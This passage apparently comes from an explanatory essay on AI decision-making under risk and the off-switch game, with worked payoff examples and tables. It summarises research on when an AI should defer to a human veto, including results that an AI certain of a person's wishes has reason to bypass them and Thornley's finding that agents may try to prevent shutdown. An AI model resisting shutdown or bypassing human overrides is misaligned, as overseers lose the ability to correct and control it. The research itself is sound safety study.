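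A human coordinator or driver may face such a choice once in a lifetime, but a designer or regulator decides all the cases at once. Thoma concludes that an AI acting for individual users should sometimes be risk averse, while one acting for whoever controls all the AIs should be risk neutral, so no setting can satisfy both. If designers adopt the users' risk attitude, they knowingly accept more deaths. If they choose risk neutrality, a company or government takes over decisions that individuals used to make, and users have to live with outcomes they would not have chosen. Sharing the responsibility does not solve this, because each side can fairly object to answering for a choice that makes sense only from the other's position.

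The argument depends on the cases being independent, as Thoma states. If the same storm could block the road to the second accident in all 100 emergencies, the designer would face a single gamble that saves either 300 people or nobody, and caution would be reasonable again. Software makes such links more likely, since one flaw can affect every car of the same model on the same day.

It also matters who bears the risk. In the rescue and driving examples, the victims are strangers to the person choosing, and before the accident any of them would have had a better chance of survival under the neutral policy. A hospital that sees thousands of women with unclear mammograms has a similar reason to use a neutral system for its default advice. With the invented biopsy numbers, that system would have advised against surgery, which the patient also decided against. But a more cautious woman might still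 want the operation, and the hospital's good average would be little comfort to her if she had cancer.

### The off-switch game

A preset risk attitude cannot correct for a faulty sensor or a missing fact, no matter who chooses it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an AI that is trying to serve a person should leave that person a veto. The AI is considering an action but is unsure how much it is worth to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

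Suppose the action has a 0.7 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.3 probability of being worth −20. Acting at once yields an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1, and switching off yields 0. If the AI waits and the person knows which case applies, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the average is 0.7 × 10, or 7. The veto therefore adds 6 to the average from acting at once, even though the AI had good reason to expect the action to help.

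If, however, the person makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, waiting yields 7(1 − e) − 6e, or 7 − 13e. This is better than acting at once only if e is below 6/13, or about 46 percent. That threshold falls quickly as the AI's proposals improve.

| Chance that the action is good | Average from acting at once | Average with a perfect veto | Veto helps if the person errs less than |
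|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 46% |
| 90% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |

In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, participants working with an AI that was right 90 percent of the time were wrong 19 percent of the time. With these payoffs, their error rate would have been just above the 18 percent limit.

A constant error rate is a simplification. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, people err less often when more is at stake. Someone might block 27 percent of the good actions, worth 10 each, but let through only 12 percent of the bad ones, worth −20 each. Waiting would then yield about 4.4. Their example of a person who should have no veto is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

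The game also shows that setting preferences in advance can be dangerous if the AI treats them as certain. Suppose the AI is certain that the action is worth exactly +10 to the user. It then expects 10 from acting and 10(1 − e) from waiting, so it does better by bypassing anyone who ever makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that an AI that is certain what the person wants has reason to wait only if the person always chooses correctly. The system should therefore treat a measured risk attitude as an estimate that it can correct from the user's behaviour. But an AI that is less sure than the evidence warrants will refer too many decisions to the user and be of little use.

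Even if the AI were certain of the person's preferences, the person would still need the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the person knows a crucial fact that the AI doesn't, the AI may choose something the person knows would be disastrous.

### Would an AI accept the override?

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that, when people are imperfectly rational, an AI will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what they want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats uncertainty as necessary, and argues that human preferences violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, as the Allais choices do.

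*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an AI that is uncertain about a person's preferences might still not defer to them. It might not value learning those preferences, or it might not be certain that waiting would reveal them. The second is also a practical worry, because someone who approves a plan in a hurry reveals very little about what they want.

The game also assumes an AI that wants what is best for the person. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, drops that assumption and proves theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues in reply that agents who care about respecting human preferences are unlikely to meet one of those conditions, because they would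 not be indifferent to dodging an order. These results concern idealised agents and do not establish how any current system behaves, but they give designers a reason to build a stop control that works whatever the AI's preferences are.

### When each side has facts the other lacks

In the original game, the person knows everything the AI does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that a veto over every action can be a mistake, even for a perfectly rational person. In the paper's example, someone wants an AI to delete files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

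| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and a person with version 2.0 should approve. The average over the four combinations is then 1. The pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the AI runs the older code at once and waits for approval only with the newer code. Running the older code loses at most 1, while running the newer code could crash the computer.

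If the AI can tell the person which code it has, the person can approve exactly the two combinations that work, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues show more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other side can safely make the whole decision. The effects of partial improvements are less predictable, and in some cases the AI should defer less often when the person has more information.

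In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) describes a case in which a person fails to use a veto. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors have detected a broken bracket, so the stack will probably fall, with an average loss of 840. The operator cannot see the bracket. She knows only that such proposals are hazardous 30 percent of the time and otherwise gain 430 on average. She therefore values the proposal at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840, or +49, and would let it go ahead even if the robot requested a review. A review would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't request one, and the stack falls.

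The operator mistakenly fails to override the robot, but she has made no error of reasoning and the robot has not misjudged her preferences. She would avoid this mistake if she understood a request for review as a warning that the robot has detected a hazard. She would then stop the robot, and the pair would lose 100 instead of 840.

The warning need not be perfect. With Tong's payoffs, the operator should stop the robot when the probability of a hazard is above 34 percent. A request for review would raise that probability from 30 to 46 percent even if the robot also requested a review in half of the safe cases. A more cautious risk setting could also have prevented this accident, but without the warning it would have stopped the 70 percent of retrievals that were safe as well.
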